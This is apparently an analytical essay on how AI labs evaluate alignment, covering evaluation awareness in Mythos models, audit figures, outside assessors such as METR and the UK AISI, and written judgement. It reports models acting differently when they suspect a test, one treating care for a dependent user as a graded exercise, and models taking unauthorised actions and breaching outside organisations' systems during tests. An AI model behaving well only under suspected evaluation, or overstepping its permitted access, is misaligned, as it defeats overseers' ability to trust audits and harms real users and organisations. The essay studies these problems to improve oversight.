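In the session with the dependent user, an early version of Mythos 5.1 behaved well. It declined to make major decisions for her and kept encouraging her to rely on a therapist and the people in her life. Anthropic then used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into plain language. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned a test, but the translations included descriptions of the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example" and as synthetic and under evaluation. The model seems to have treated its care for her as a graded exercise.

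Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This recognition may appear in the model's reasoning or only in its internal activity. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get good scores that are a poor guide to how it treats real users. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a passage from Claude's constitution that calls for consistent behaviour whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. The passage doesn't require the model to be unaware of tests, which would be hard to achieve as models get better at understanding their situation.

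Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from the model's audit, readings of its internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator model examined each transcript with tools for taking these readings, and a judge gave a score from 1 to 10. Transcripts that scored 6 or more counted as showing the connection.

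The model may have noticed the test in more than 43% of transcripts, because scores from 2 to 5 include cases where it may have noticed but the readings did not connect this to anything it did. The figure also doesn't mean that 43% of its good behaviour was fake, since awareness can shape a choice harmlessly or make behaviour worse. Anthropic's analysis of the early version of Mythos 5.1 found cases in which the model concluded that a scenario was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

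The figure means little by itself. Suppose the judge finds serious misconduct in two of 100 transcripts, and awareness shaped a choice in 43. The true number of bad cases could be as high as 45, if awareness had hidden misconduct in all 43, or as low as zero, if both bad cases occurred only because the model thought nothing was real. As cheema complains, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect in Mythos 5.2, so readers can't tell how much to discount the audit.

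Researchers can study this effect by suppressing the internal signals that correspond to "this is a test" and rerunning the scenario to see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic included such experiments in its system card for Mythos Preview. If the model in the dependence scenario still pointed the user towards her friends when it no longer suspected a test, the audit score would be much more convincing.

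For some commitments, researchers can more easily keep a model from recognizing a test by studying conversations that have already happened, as Sharma and colleagues did for disempowerment. But they can only do this after release, so it isn't a safe way to find out what a new model would do when asked to help with a coup.

### The narrowing claim applied to alignment

Applied to alignment evaluations, the claim that ethics narrows means that labs test for less than they promise, and that the considerations they don't test lose influence over releases because they are hard to score.

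Anthropic's alignment evaluations cover honesty, autonomy and democracy, and they test whether a model follows the constitution as a whole. But they cover how a model acts towards a user much better than what the user is like a year later, and requests to attack democratic institutions much better than gradual changes in public opinion.

The second part is true of slow effects on society, which have no visible role in these releases, but not of deception at OpenAI. The evidence suggests that user autonomy and important omissions have some influence at Anthropic, though weak, since the company collects and publishes the scores but doesn't say what result would delay a model.

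The third part is the weakest. If scoring were the main obstacle, a consideration should gain influence once someone can score it. Anthropic can score support for autonomy, however imperfectly, but has no published rule for what to do when the score falls. Severity seems to matter more, since labs have been willing to act on rough and disputed evidence about cyberattacks and deceptive agents, which they consider dangerous. Difficulty of measurement better explains why slow social effects are left out, because no run of 4,100 simulated sessions could reveal them, however much the lab cared.

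The roughness of a lab's autonomy score might explain why the lab attaches no strict rule to it, but it wouldn't explain the absence of softer rules. A bad gating measure could push assistants towards paternalism, so the lab would have good reason not to use the score as a gate. But it could still require someone to write a page of explanation whenever the score fell, and the score wouldn't need to be very precise for that.

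### Outside assessors and written judgement

Outside assessors can look beyond the dimensions a lab has chosen to measure. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine transcripts, one of them at length. This is closer to an accident investigation than to a benchmark, and it can consider factors such as what the model appeared to believe about its situation.

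Working with outsiders can also expose gaps in a lab's own search for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling material for METR, it noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and it then found the fourth case. It went on to search roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the company found no other case as serious.

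In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the disclosures of these incidents had made it less certain, although no audit score had changed. Evaluators can include this kind of evidence in a written assessment but not in an average over 4,100 sessions.

Outside evaluations can also be as narrow as a benchmark. METR assessed Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement that covered only the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) drafted its summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. In November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding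 up research at Anthropic. That assessment drew on much more internal information, which suggests that evaluators can get deeper access when a lab agrees to it.

Other outsiders work from the documents alone. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they are. A reviewer working this way can notice that a lab has stopped reporting something, but can't find a problem the lab never looked for.

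Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it for a written opinion on whether a draft of the alignment section for Mythos 5.1 was fair. The model called the draft accurate but had reservations about what it included and left out. For example, the list of blind spots didn't mention that coverage of some rare but serious behaviours was thin. A score couldn't have expressed this useful criticism. But the reviewer came from the same family as the model under review, and it compared the draft with what Anthropic's staff had already discussed, with no way to get users' views.

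Readers can't easily tell what would have changed a written judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for its risk decisions and then goes by "vibes", though he thinks the decisions are usually good. He wants the company to state what result would have crossed the next threshold for biological weapons. He also disputes its decision on automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up such work at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He could make that argument because an outside group had produced a figure that Anthropic did not control.

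Nobody outside the labs seems to have a comparable mandate to assess effects on personal autonomy. A lab could give one to a psychologist or a consumer group, with permission to interview heavy users, read the results of long trials and publish an opinion before each major release. The opinion wouldn't need to set a threshold, but the people who approve the release would have to receive it and answer it in writing.
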